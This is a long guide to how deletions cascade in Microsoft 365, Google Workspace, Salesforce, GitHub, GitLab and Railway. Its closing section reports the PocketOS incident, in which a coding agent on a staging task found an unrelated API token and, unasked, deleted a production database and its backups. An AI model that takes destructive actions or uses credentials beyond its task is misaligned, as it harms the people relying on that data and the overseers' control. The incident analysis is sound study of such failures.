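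On the reference page for that call, Microsoft says that "user resources, including their mailbox and license assignments" come back if someone restores the user within 30 days. The user also returns to their groups. Microsoft doesn't mention OneDrive there, or any automated flows, forms or Power BI reporting workspaces the user created. These could be among the "user resources", but an agent can't conclude that they are. If a flow sends invoices every night in the user's name, an agent can't tell from the page whether the flow keeps running after the deletion or comes back when the account is restored.

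### Holds and unpaid storage

Google ends retention rules when a company deletes a user, but Microsoft lets them continue. If a retention policy covers the mailbox, Microsoft keeps it as an "inactive mailbox" after the account is deleted. Microsoft's *Learn about inactive mailboxes* says the mailbox stays inactive until someone removes the policy. Holds have the same effect. When an administrator removes the last hold, the mailbox enters the normal 30-day recovery period, and then Microsoft permanently deletes it.

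Retention policies also override OneDrive's default 30-day timetable, and can keep files longer or delete them sooner. If the OneDrive is on hold for a legal case, the manager still receives emails saying that Microsoft is about to delete it, even though Microsoft won't delete it while the hold lasts.

Microsoft's legal search tools don't search the recycle bin, so a new hold to preserve evidence can't find files that are already there. A company that learned of a lawsuit 40 days after deleting a user might have to restore the user's OneDrive before placing the hold. An agent deleting a user can't know whether someone will need such a hold next month.

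Microsoft's *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts* described how, until recently, a retention policy or hold could keep a deleted user's OneDrive for as long as the policy or hold was in force. *MC1381110*, Microsoft's June 2026 notice to administrators, set a limit for accounts that have no licence and that the customer doesn't pay for separately. Microsoft makes an unlicensed OneDrive read-only after 60 days and archives it after 93. After 12 months without payment, it may delete the files even if they are on legal hold. These deletions can begin in July 2027.

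The notice covers OneDrives that lose their licence because a company deleted the user. It should make little difference to companies that use the default settings and have no hold, because Microsoft already deletes those files by about day 123. It mainly affects files that a company has deliberately kept. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Delete Unlicensed OneDrive for Business Accounts* says the "big difference" from the old arrangement is that Microsoft can override retention and holds. Microsoft says only that it "might" delete the data, but the article predicts that it will. Education and government customers are exempt.

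It is also unclear how long lawyers can search these files. Microsoft's notice says they remain searchable until permanent deletion, but Smikar's *Unlicensed OneDrive Accounts* (2026) says Microsoft removes them from legal searches after 275 days. Smikar sells archiving software, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risk, although the rest of its timetable broadly matches the notice.

Getting files out of the archive can be expensive. *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts* lists a reactivation fee of $0.60 per gigabyte. Once a company turns on billing, it also pays $0.05 per gigabyte each month for every archived unlicensed account. In Microsoft's example, a company with 100 such accounts of one terabyte each needs the files from one of them. It pays $614.40 to reactivate that account and then $5,120 a month to store all 100.

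The company can avoid the reactivation fee by giving the user a licence again, but only if the user hasn't been permanently deleted. Removing the licence but keeping the account isn't safe, because Exchange Online deletes an unlicensed user's mailbox data after 30 days, and the user's OneDrive starts to move towards the archive. An agent told to "save money but keep the files" could lose the mail by removing only the licence.

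### One leaver on both platforms

Suppose a company uses both suites, and an agent deletes its payroll manager, Marta, from each of them on Wednesday 4 November 2026. The agent calls the two APIs directly and doesn't transfer anything. The company has the default settings and no holds or retention policies, and Marta's manager is listed in Entra ID. The Google calendar change has reached the company by then. The table shows what the company can recover if it notices a loss on day 21 (25 November) or day 40 (14 December).

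| What Marta's account owned | Day 21 | Day 40 | Who can recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Drive files | gone since day 20 | gone | nobody |
| Secondary Google calendars | gone | gone | nobody |
| Microsoft account and group memberships | recoverable | gone | a User Administrator, until day 30 |
| Exchange mailbox | recoverable with the account | probably gone | a User Administrator, until day 30 |
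| OneDrive files | still in place | in the recycle bin | Marta's manager can copy them until day 30; an administrator can restore them until about 7 March 2027 |

In the first case, the company misses Google's deadline by one day. No administrator can restore the payroll spreadsheet if it was in Marta's Drive, but her manager can open it if it was in her OneDrive. On day 40, her OneDrive files are still recoverable, but her account isn't, and her mailbox probably isn't either.

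The platforms also differ in when colleagues are likely to notice. Google keeps Marta's files for 20 days, but nobody can open them unless someone restores her account. A colleague who tries to open the spreadsheet on day 2 finds out in time, but one who uses it only at the end of each month might not. Microsoft says colleagues lose access to shared OneDrive files when it moves them to the recycle bin, which suggests that the files work normally until 4 December. A colleague could therefore first notice on 14 December, with 83 days left to restore them. An agent that heard no complaints in the first week could mistake that for evidence that nobody needed the files.

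Transferring the Google files before the call would have saved the spreadsheet. The company might still have lost a payroll calendar, because it would have had to transfer that separately.

### Deleting a group instead of a user

Members of a Microsoft 365 group can share a mailbox, a website for files and a team in Microsoft Teams. If Marta is in the payroll group and the company deletes her account, these stay with the group. But everyone in the group can lose access to them if an agent deletes the group itself, even though their accounts still exist.

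Graph can restore some deleted directory items for up to 30 days, but Microsoft warns that it can't restore security groups, which companies use to control who has access to what. An agent told to delete "the payroll group" should therefore first find out which type of group it is. Restoring one item also may not restore everything connected to it. For example, restoring an application's registration doesn't restore its "service principal", the identity the application uses in the company's directory, which must be restored separately. An agent therefore can't conclude from the 30-day period alone that a group's team, website and mailbox would all return intact.

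After a user's account is deleted, Google keeps the groups that the user created, even if the user was the only member.

### Cloud projects behind a user account

Deleting a personal Google account also deletes any cloud projects that it alone owns and that don't belong to an organization. Google Cloud's May 2024 description of data deletion says that the company may first allow a recovery period of up to 30 days, depending on the account's past activity.

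It is unclear whether the same happens when a company deletes an employee's account. The May 2024 text covers people who delete their own accounts and doesn't mention accounts that a company manages. Google's help page for administrators says that the user's permissions stay attached to resources for up to 30 days. It also says that if the user isn't a member of a Google Cloud organization, their projects "become orphaned", meaning that they survive without an owner instead of being deleted. If an agent finds that the employee is the only owner of such a project, it should ask for a second owner before deleting the user.

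Google uses the term "Google Workspace account" in two senses. On the help page, it can mean one employee's account. In the May 2024 text, it means the whole company's account, and deleting it also deletes the company's Google Cloud organization. An agent asked to "delete the Workspace account" after someone leaves should check that it is about to delete a single user.

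## Deleting a Salesforce record that has dependent records

Companies use Salesforce to keep track of their customers, sales and support requests. Salesforce stores this data as records in objects, which resemble rows in database tables. It supplies standard objects such as Account (a customer company), Contact (a person who works there), Opportunity (a possible sale) and Case (a support request), and companies can add custom objects. Deleting one record can remove many others, and how many depends largely on how the company's administrators have linked the objects.

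### Master-detail and lookup relationships

In a master-detail relationship, a detail record can't exist without its master. It has the same owner as the master, and the same people can see it. According to Salesforce's *Relationships Among Standard Objects and Fields*, deleting a master record also deletes its detail records. Salesforce's training material gives the example of a property for sale and the offers on it. If the owner takes the property off the market, the estate agency can delete the property and all its offers together.

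A lookup relationship is looser. For example, a record for a van might contain a link to the building site where the van is parked. If someone deletes the site, the effect on the van's record depends on a setting that Salesforce's *CustomField* lists with three values:

- SetNull, the default, clears the link and keeps the van's record.
- Restrict prevents anyone from deleting the site while the link exists.
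- Cascade deletes the van's record too.

Salesforce's documentation can mislead an agent about lookups. *Relationships Among Standard Objects and Fields* says that a lookup "has no effect on deletion or security", which is wrong if an administrator has chosen Restrict or Cascade. The description of Cascade is also unclear, because "Deletes the lookup record and associated lookup fields" could mean that only the link disappears from the van's record. An administrators' handbook from Packt is clearer, since it calls the option "Delete this record also" and compares it to master-detail.

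*Cascade Delete on Lookup Relationship in Salesforce* explains that a customer has to ask Salesforce support to enable cascade delete and answer some questions to confirm the request. An agent can't assume that it's disabled for a particular customer, but a program can read an object's relationships before deleting anything.

Some records have two masters. In one of Salesforce's examples, a company tracks product defects in an object called Issue. One issue can affect several cases, and one case can involve several issues, so the company adds a "junction" object with a record for each pairing. Deleting either the issue or the case deletes the record that pairs them. A Google Cloud project with two owners is better protected, because it survives until the last owner leaves. Salesforce says that which master is "primary" also affects deletion, but its description of that setting doesn't explain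 how.

### One call, 73 records

Suppose a construction company has created three custom objects, Site, Inspection and Defect, and linked them with master-detail relationships. One of its sites has 12 inspections, and each inspection has 5 defects. When work at the site finishes, the company asks an agent to remove the site from Salesforce.

The agent sends one record ID through the API's delete call, whose only argument is a list of record IDs, according to Salesforce's *delete()*. Salesforce deletes the site, then everything below it. *Master-Detail Relationship*, a glossary entry from Xappex, a company that makes Salesforce tools, confirms that the cascade reaches "subdetail" records as well as details. The call deletes 1 + 12 + (12 × 5) = 73 records in total, so the fan-out is 72.

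The agent may not learn this from the response. Salesforce's sample code prints the ID of each record the caller asked to delete, or an error if the deletion failed. For this site, it would print one ID.

A single call can contain up to 200 IDs, so an agent deleting 200 sites of this size would remove 14,600 records at once. The caller can ask Salesforce to undo all the deletions if any of them fails. Otherwise, some sites may be deleted while others remain.

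An agent could also delete a parent when it meant to delete a child. Salesforce's *Delete Records Using sObject Relationships*, from the documentation for a release still in preview, describes a call that takes a record's ID and one of its relationship fields, then deletes the parent that the field points to. If the agent made this call with a defect's ID, it would delete the inspection and all 5 of its defects, and with an inspection's ID it would delete all 73 records.

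### Triggers that don't run

Many companies add their own safeguards in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. An Apex trigger is code that runs when a record changes and can, for example, log or refuse a deletion. But according to Salesforce's *Operations That Don't Invoke Triggers*, triggers run only for the records that initiate a delete, not for those deleted in a cascade.

Suppose the construction company must keep inspections for seven years, and has written a trigger that blocks the deletion of any inspection newer than that. An employee who tries to delete last month's inspection gets an error. But an agent that deletes the site also deletes that inspection, with no error, because the inspection trigger doesn't run when the call names only the site. If the company also uses a trigger to log deleted defects, the log will include none of the 60 defects deleted with the site.

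Salesforce applies some checks of its own to child records. Deleting a case also deletes its comments, its history and its links to solutions, but the whole deletion fails if one of the comments is in use or can't be deleted. The seven-year rule exists only in the company's trigger, and an agent that read about Salesforce's check could wrongly conclude that the rule would also stop the call.

The company can protect the inspections by putting the check on the site instead. A trigger on Site would run when the agent deletes the site, and could block the deletion if any of the inspections were recent. Since Salesforce's Winter '24 release, administrators have also been able to do this without writing Apex. According to Salesforce's blog for administrators, they can use Flow, an automation tool, to block a deletion and show the user a message that explains why. An agent could use that explanation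 to decide what to do next, whereas after a generic error it might look for another way to delete the site.

Either check works only while the site is at the top of the master-detail chain. If the company later adds a Region object and makes sites its detail records, deleting a region will delete its sites without running their triggers.

### Records the caller can't see

Sharing settings, which control who can see and change particular records, offer little separate protection for detail records. An inspection inherits the settings of its site, and a custom detail object can't have sharing rules of its own. The company therefore can't use a sharing rule to give an agent full access to a site but not to its inspections.

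It is less clear whether the agent also needs general permission to delete inspections and defects. Salesforce says the caller must have sufficient rights to delete the records it specifies, and may need access to their parent object, but doesn't say whether it checks the caller's rights to each child in a cascade. To delete a junction record directly, a user must have the required access to both masters, but Salesforce doesn't specify whether a user who deletes one master also needs access to the other.

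Packt's handbook is more definite about lookups set to Cascade, stating that the deletion bypasses security and sharing settings. Suppose the company keeps confidential injury reports that link to sites through such a lookup. An agent with no access to the reports could delete every report linked to a site by deleting the site. Even if the agent first listed the site's linked records, the list would leave out any reports it wasn't allowed to see. Azure's resource groups have a similar weakness.

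### Deleting or merging an account

Deleting an account can also delete its contacts, its opportunities, and the tasks and calendar events linked to it. Salesforce's *Triggers and Recovered Records* says only that an opportunity "may" be deleted with its account, partly because some opportunities prevent the deletion. Salesforce's blog for administrators describes built-in rules that stop anyone from deleting an account that has any cases or any opportunities the company won.

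These rules protect the records of customers who have bought something or asked for help, but not those of a prospective customer who has done neither, even if the sales team has spent two years building up contacts and notes. An agent asked to remove inactive accounts would probably find many accounts like this.

An example in Salesforce's *Deleting Records* finds every account named "DotCom" and deletes them all. An agent that copied this pattern to remove one customer would also delete any unrelated company with the same name.

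Many companies don't let most users delete accounts, because deleting an account also deletes its child records. But merging duplicate accounts requires permission to delete them, so an agent set up to merge duplicates can also delete accounts. According to Salesforce's *Triggers and Merge Statements*, a merge deletes the losing record but moves its children to the winning one. If two accounts represent the same customer, merging them keeps the contacts and opportunities from both, while deleting the duplicate could remove its contacts and opportunities.

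A trigger that blocks account deletions may also block a merge. Salesforce runs the account's "before delete" trigger at the start of a merge, as it does for an ordinary deletion. It adds the winning record's ID to the losing record only after deleting the losing record, so the "before delete" trigger can't use that ID to distinguish a merge from an ordinary deletion. No triggers run for the child records that move to the winning record.

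### Restoring records from the Recycle Bin

Salesforce moves deleted records to a Recycle Bin, where they can be restored for 15 days, according to its documentation as of October 2026. The backup company Own says customers can extend this to 30 days through a feature of Salesforce Classic, the older interface. Users of Lightning, the newer one, may have to switch to Classic to find records deleted more than 15 days ago.

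If the construction company restores its site within the recovery period, all 12 inspections and 60 defects return with it, but they don't appear separately in the bin. Spanning's *Backup Cloud and Data Security Salesforce*, from another company that sells backups, likewise explains that a user sees a deleted account in the bin but not its contacts or opportunities. A program can find the child records with a query that includes deleted records, but it can't restore them individually.

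To recover a single inspection, the company therefore has to restore the whole site. It could then move the inspection to another site and delete the restored site again, but only if an administrator has allowed detail records to change masters.

A child record is much harder to recover if someone deletes it before its parent. Suppose the agent deletes one inspection on Monday and the site on Tuesday. When the agent deletes the site, Salesforce permanently deletes Monday's inspection. If the company restores the site on Wednesday, it gets back the other 11 inspections and their 55 defects, but not Monday's inspection or, presumably, its 5 defects.

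An agent that tries to be careful by deleting the dependent records first could cause a larger loss. It may be used to doing this because some platforms refuse to delete a container until it is empty. In Salesforce, triggers then run for every record, because the agent names each one, but almost nothing is recoverable afterwards.

| | Delete only the site | Delete the defects, then the inspections, then the site |
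|---|---|---|
| Records the agent names | 1 | 73 |
| Records Salesforce removes | 73 | 73 |
| Records whose delete triggers run | 1 | 73 |
| Records the company can restore | 73 | 1 |

The table covers the case where no trigger blocks a deletion. If a trigger enforced the company's seven-year rule for inspections, an agent working from the bottom up would delete the defects and then get an error when it tried to delete the inspections. The company could still restore the defects, because their inspections would still exist. An agent that deleted only the site would get no such error, but the company could restore everything.

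When someone restores a deleted record, Salesforce also restores all custom lookup relationships and some standard ones, such as the link between an asset and a product. It doesn't restore a link that someone has replaced in the meantime. If deleting the site cleared the link in the van's record, restoring the site restores that link. But if an agent noticed the blank field and assigned the van to a different site before the restoration, the van stays assigned to that site and the recovery is less complete.

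Undelete triggers, which run when someone restores a record, have the same limitation as delete triggers. If Salesforce restores an account and its opportunity together, only the account's trigger runs. Suppose the construction company books its inspectors through another system, and has a trigger on Site that cancels the bookings when someone deletes the site. The code that rebooks the inspectors has to be on Site too, because an undelete trigger on Inspection wouldn't run when someone restores the site. Otherwise, the restored inspections would look normal in Salesforce but would have no inspector booked.

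A very large deletion may shorten the recovery period. According to AdvologixPM's *Introduction to the Recycling Bin*, a help page for software that runs on Salesforce, the bin holds 25 records per megabyte of the customer's storage, or 25,000 per gigabyte. When the bin is full, Salesforce removes the oldest records, provided they have been there for at least two hours. The backup company GRAX gives a similar figure but says Salesforce's documentation doesn't define the limit clearly.

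It is also unclear whether records deleted in a cascade count towards the limit. If they do, an agent that deleted 200 sites in each of two calls would put 29,200 records in the bin, and a company with one gigabyte of storage could start losing some of them the same day.

### Users

An agent can't delete a Salesforce user. Salesforce's *User* says that users can't be deleted through either the interface or the API, and advises companies to be careful when creating them for that reason. A company deactivates a user instead, which stops the person from signing in. If the company in the earlier example had also used Salesforce, Marta's user record would still have existed on day 40.

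The reference page for the delete call suggests that users can be deleted, because it lists User among the exceptions to a rule about deleting several types of record in one call. An agent should follow the User page instead, which states explicitly that users can't be deleted and doesn't include the delete call in its list of supported calls.

The User page is less consistent about how to deactivate someone. One passage says a company can deactivate users in the interface, and mentions the API only for customers and partners who sign in through a portal. But the description of the field that records whether a user is active says the API can change it too, so an agent may be able to deactivate an employee by updating that field.

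Deactivating users can still permanently delete their subscriptions to each other. Salesforce users can follow each other to see updates, and deactivating a user soft-deletes these subscriptions in both directions. They return if the company reactivates the user. But if a company deactivates several users who follow each other at once, Salesforce deletes the subscriptions between them twice, which makes the loss permanent. An agent that processed a list of leavers as a single batch could cause this, although the loss would be small compared with a mailbox or a folder of files. The interface has an option to remove a deactivated user from teams automatically, but the API doesn't support this.

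## Deleting a GitHub repository and its forks

A GitHub repository holds a program's code and the history of changes to it. Developers also use GitHub to report problems and review each other's work. Whether deleting a repository also deletes its forks, the copies other people have made of it, depends mainly on who is allowed to see the repository.

A fork is a copy on GitHub that stays linked to the original, called the upstream repository. A local clone is a copy on a developer's computer, where GitHub can't delete it. According to GitHub's *Forks*, each fork can have its own issues (reports of bugs and tasks), pull requests (proposals to merge a change) and wiki. A clone normally contains only the code and its history, so it can't fully replace a fork. An upstream repository, its forks and any forks of those forks form a repository network.

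Suppose a company keeps the code for its ordering tool in a private repository called "orders". Priya, a developer there, has forked the repository to her personal account. She has spent three weeks building a payment screen in her fork and hasn't yet proposed merging it into the original.

### Private, public and internal repositories

If an agent deletes "orders", GitHub also deletes Priya's fork, because deleting a private repository deletes its private forks, including those in other people's accounts. If "orders" were public, her fork would survive, and GitHub would make one of the active public forks the new upstream repository. *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility* says GitHub chooses the oldest active one, but it was written for a self-hosted version that GitHub discontinued in June 2026. Later pull requests would go to the new upstream, so its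 owner could receive proposals meant for the company.

Large customers can also have internal repositories, which are visible across their enterprise. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* warns that deleting an internal repository also deletes all its forks. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about who can see those forks. One edition of *Forks*, for a self-hosted version of GitHub, says that a fork owned by an organization is internal and a fork owned by a person is private. The edition for the version 3.22 release candidate says that all the forks are private.

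Changing a repository's visibility before deleting it can save the forks:

| What someone does | What happens to existing forks |
|---|---|
| Deletes a private or internal repository | GitHub deletes them |
| Deletes a public repository | they survive, and one becomes the new upstream |
| Makes a public repository private, then deletes it | they stay public in a separate network |
| Makes a private repository public, then deletes it | they stay private, each in its own network |
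| Changes an internal repository's visibility, then deletes it | they survive in a separate network |

The last three rows rely on the discontinued version's text about deletion, but GitHub's current documentation confirms that the first two of those visibility changes separate the forks from the original.

An agent therefore can't predict what will happen to the forks from the repository's current visibility alone. If "orders" was public until last week, it may have public forks that will survive its deletion. An agent told to get leaked code off the internet could make the repository private and then delete it, and every public fork would still be online.

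Making a private repository public to save its forks would be worse. GitHub then makes all its commits (saved sets of changes) visible to everyone, including those pushed to private forks. Priya's fork would survive, but strangers could read her unfinished payment screen. Making a public repository private also has a permanent effect, because GitHub removes the stars and watchers of users who lose access and doesn't restore them if the repository becomes public again.

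An agent can remove Priya's fork by deleting "orders", even without permission to delete the fork itself. Admin permission for "orders" is normally enough, unless the company's policy blocks deletion. According to the documentation for the self-hosted edition, an organization's owners can read forks of its repositories in other organizations but can't delete them. They could still remove those forks by deleting the upstream repository if it is private.

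GitHub's website asks the user to read a warning and type the repository's name before deleting it. Typing the name helps prevent deleting the wrong repository, but it doesn't alert Priya that her fork is about to be deleted.

### Removing a person's access

Changing permissions can delete forks even though the original repository stays. If the company removes a contractor, Lena, from "orders", GitHub deletes her forks of it, including any work she hadn't merged or copied elsewhere.

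Deleting a team can have the same effect. Suppose eight people can see "orders" because they belong to the mobile team, and each has a private fork. Three of them also have access through another team. If an agent deletes the mobile team to tidy up the company's list of teams, GitHub deletes the other five people's forks, even though the agent never named a repository.

Collaborators removed from a private repository in a personal account used to keep their forks. GitHub announced in *Greater control over forks of your private repositories* that they no longer would. But Lena keeps any local clone, and GitHub makes the company responsible for ensuring that she deletes confidential material from it. Removing her access could therefore delete the issues and pull requests in her fork while leaving the company's code on her laptop.

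Forks in another organization may remain when an individual loses access to the original repository. The documentation for the self-hosted edition says they do, while the current GitHub.com documentation says only that they aren't always deleted. On self-hosted systems that use LDAP Sync, which copies team membership from a company directory, a person removed from a repository loses access, but GitHub keeps their forks. If the person joins a team with access to the original within three months, the next sync restores their access to the forks.

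When a user converts a personal account into an organization, GitHub also deletes any forks of private repositories that the user made with that account, according to its *Personal account reference*. An agent that treated the conversion as only a change of account type could miss this, and the user can't convert the account back.

### Issues, wikis and releases

Deleting a repository also deletes its issues, pull requests and wiki. The repository can also contain releases, which are published versions of the program, often with attached files such as installers.

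GitHub has changed its warnings about what is permanently lost when a repository is deleted. An older version of GitHub's *Deleting a repository* said the steps would "permanently delete the repository, wiki, issues, and comments". A later edition for self-hosted GitHub listed only release attachments and team permissions, and the current GitHub.com warning lists only team permissions. An agent that retrieved one of the many discontinued versions could get the wrong list.

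The shorter warning may mean that more of the repository is now recoverable, but it doesn't establish that everything it omits is recoverable. GitHub says restoring a repository recovers its "contents", but doesn't list them. An agent can reduce the risk by saving the release files and recording which teams have access before it deletes anything.

### Restoring a repository

As of October 2026, GitHub lets users restore a deleted repository within 90 days. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, people can restore their own repositories, and an organization's owners can restore the organization's. But nobody can restore a repository this way until every other repository in its fork network has been deleted or has left the network.

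A public repository with forks is harder to restore than a private one. If an agent deletes a public repository with one fork, the fork survives and prevents the owner from restoring the original. The fork still has the code, but not the original's issues and pull requests. Deleting a private repository also deletes its forks, so they don't block its restoration.

After the private "orders" and all its forks are deleted, the company's owners can restore the original. GitHub doesn't say that this also restores Priya's fork, whereas Salesforce restores a deleted record's children along with the record. The fork was in her account, so she would have to restore it herself. But read literally, the rule would block her because "orders" would be back in the network. If she restored her fork first, it could block the company from restoring "orders". GitHub may handle this case differently in practice,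 but an agent can't rely on that.

Lena also can't restore her fork herself, from the moment it is deleted. The company removed her access without deleting "orders", so the network still contains the original.

An owner who can't restore a repository can contact GitHub Support, but GitHub doesn't promise that the request will succeed. Another edition of GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* limits this option to customers on paid plans, which could rule out Lena if her personal account is free.

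A deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration. An agent that checks before then might wrongly conclude that the deletion was permanent.

According to the self-hosted edition of GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, by contrast, an enterprise owner can restore a repository that belonged to a fork network, but it comes back detached from that network. Release attachments and team permissions aren't restored. The software purges a deleted repository after 90 days, unless its owner is under a legal hold.

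### Commits that outlive their fork

Deleting a fork may not remove its code from GitHub. Repositories in the same fork network share data, so a commit pushed to the fork can still be accessible from other repositories in the network, including the upstream repository, after the fork is deleted.

Suppose Tom accidentally commits a payment system's password to his fork of a public repository, then asks an agent to delete the fork so that nobody can see the password. Deleting it removes the issues and wiki he kept there, but someone may still be able to read the password through other repositories in the fork network. The company needs to change the password whether or not the fork is deleted.

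GitHub's current documentation says contributions from a deleted fork "can remain accessible". GitHub's older *About permissions and visibility of forks* said they "will still be accessible". Neither gives a date when the commits disappear, so an agent shouldn't report that a password in them has been removed.

Fewer people could see the commit in a private network, unless the company later makes the upstream repository public. GitHub then also publishes commits that people had pushed to the repository's private forks. These could include commits from forks that someone had already deleted, since those commits can remain in the network.

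### Organizations and personal accounts

According to GitHub's *Deleting an organization account*, deleting an organization permanently removes all its repositories, forks of private repositories, wikis, issues and pull requests. GitHub can't restore them, whereas the company would have had 90 days to restore a single deleted repository. If the company wants to save money, it can move the organization to the free plan instead. It can also archive the organization, which makes it read-only.

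GitHub also deletes any packages that the organization published there, which can break other people's projects. After 90 days, somebody else can take the organization's name. GitHub permanently retires the full address (organization name and repository name) of some public repositories, such as those with more than 100 clones in the week before the deletion. If an address isn't retired, a stranger who takes the organization's name could put different code there, and programs that still use the address might download it.

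Deleting a personal account removes the repositories it owns and forks of private repositories, along with their issues, pull requests and wikis. GitHub's *About moving your work to an organization* says the person's issues, pull requests and comments in other people's repositories remain, attributed to a placeholder called the ghost user. GitHub's *Deleting your personal account* warns that GitHub can't restore the account's content afterwards.

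GitHub won't delete the account of an organization's only owner until they transfer ownership or delete the organization. An agent told to delete the account could do either, but deleting the organization would also delete everyone else's repositories there. Transferring ownership would avoid that loss.

### How GitLab differs

GitLab, another platform for hosting code, calls a repository and the tools around it a project, and lets companies organize projects into groups. GitLab (2025) announced in July that all deleted projects and groups, including those of free users, would enter a "pending deletion" state. It had just extended the pending period on GitLab.com from 7 days to 30. Users can restore projects and groups themselves during this period, and GitLab shows when it will permanently delete a group.

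That recovery period is shorter than GitHub's 90 days, but deleting a whole group is safer than deleting a GitHub organization, which has no recovery period. According to an older version of GitLab's documentation, a group's owner could skip the wait and immediately delete the group with its subgroups, projects, issues and merge requests (GitLab's equivalent of pull requests).

GitLab's *Manage projects* distinguishes between deleting a project once, which leaves it pending deletion, and deleting it a second time. An agent using the website might see the project still listed, assume the first attempt had failed, and delete it again. Where GitLab still allows immediate deletion, the second deletion could end the recovery period. GitLab described a setting that would prevent immediate deletion in a change to its documentation, so the outcome may depend on how the installation is configured.

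For users, GitLab's *Delete users* gives administrators of self-hosted and dedicated installations two options:

| | Delete user | Delete user and contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal projects | deleted | deleted |
| Comments on other people's work | moved to a ghost user | deleted |
| Groups with no other direct owner | GitLab refuses the deletion | deleted, with their projects |
| Commits | keep the user's details | keep the user's details |

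The version 18.8 copy of GitLab's *Delete users* confirms that the second option deletes the user's comments on other users' issues and merge requests. Those discussions could lose the explanation for a decision even though the code is intact.

GitLab warns that the second option, which deletes a user and their contributions, may remove more than intended. Suppose Ravi is the only direct owner of the billing group, which sits inside the engineering group. His manager owns the engineering group and so inherits ownership of billing. GitLab doesn't count inherited ownership, so deleting Ravi and his contributions also deletes the billing group and its projects. If an agent tried "Delete user" first and GitLab blocked the deletion, switching to the second option would delete Ravi and the group with him. Adding another direct owner to the billing group first would avoid this.

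The first option can still delete shared work, because a personal project is deleted with the account even if several colleagues contribute to it. GitLab doesn't say on its page about users whether those projects get the usual 30 days. An agent shouldn't assume that they do, because in July 2025 GitLab was still working to make deletions from the administrators' area follow the same process as other deletions. GitLab suggests blocking a user as an alternative to deleting them.

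A GitLab.com account also enters a "pending deletion" state when its owner deletes it, but without a 30-day recovery period. GitLab blocks the account and usually finishes deleting it within one or two hours, or up to seven days if it has comments, issues or similar contributions.

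## Deletions that also remove the backups

A company that discovers a deletion too late to undo it can still restore the data from a backup, unless the deletion removed the backup too. Some platforms treat a backup as part of the resource it protects, so one call deletes both. An AI agent made such a call in April 2026, when it deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

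PocketOS kept its database on a volume at Railway, a hosting company. A volume is a virtual disk that keeps a program's files when the program restarts. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can back up a volume manually or on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. The backups are "copy-on-write", meaning Railway stores only the data that a backup doesn't share with the volume or other backups. If 1 gigabyte of a 40-gigabyte volume has changed since yesterday's backup, that backup takes up about 1 gigabyte of its own and shares the other 39 with the live volume.

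This makes backups quick and cheap, and they work well for undoing a mistake inside the volume, such as emptying the wrong table, but they don't protect against losing the volume. In the fan-out procedure, the volume is the named container, and the database and every backup enter the set in round 1.

When a customer restores a backup, Railway puts the data on a new volume and leaves the previous volume in the project, disconnected. Any backups newer than the restored one stay on the previous volume. An agent told to remove unused volumes could therefore delete the customer's most recent backups.

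### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched sign-in credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

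The agent looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the ID of the volume that held the production database, the one PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted his account on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion took place "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also give 24 April. Some reports give 25 April instead. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), for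 example, gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

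Crane posted about the deletion roughly 30 hours after it happened, and news reports often describe this period as a 30-hour outage, although his customers were working again with old data by the time he posted. They got the missing three months back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib's report for ABC News, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday 27 April, which a difference in time zones could explain.

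It is unclear which copy Railway used. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer in case a data centre fails. He also says the deletion cascaded to the customer's backups and made them "look unavailable" in the interface, which suggests that they still existed. Cooper mentioned both kinds of backup to ABC News but did not say which he had restored.

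### What is established

Railway confirmed the central facts, but much of the story rests on Crane's account or on text that the agent wrote afterwards.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An agent found a token and used it to delete a production volume through the API | Crane and Railway agree |
| The token gave access to everything in the account | Crane and Railway agree |
| Railway restored the data | Crane and Railway agree |
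| PocketOS created the token only to manage domains, and Railway gave no warning of its wider powers | Crane; Railway concedes that its process didn't make the choice of access level obvious |
| The agent was on a staging task and met a credential mismatch | Crane; Railway says only that it was fixing "something unrelated" |
| The agent expected the deletion to affect only staging | the agent's later explanation |

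Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Crane's post also contradicts itself in places. He quotes a reply that Cooper made on X soon after the deletion, but later complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly. As of late April, Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the call "would be scoped to staging only", and that it hadn't checked the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the command and an unhappy user. The agent could have written the same answer whatever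 led to the call. A session log could show whether it opened Railway's documentation, but Crane's post includes only the command and the explanation.

The agent also claimed to have broken every principle it was given. The one system rule it quoted in full prohibits destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover deleting a database through a request to a hosting company, although its purpose clearly does.

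### Railway's documentation in April 2026

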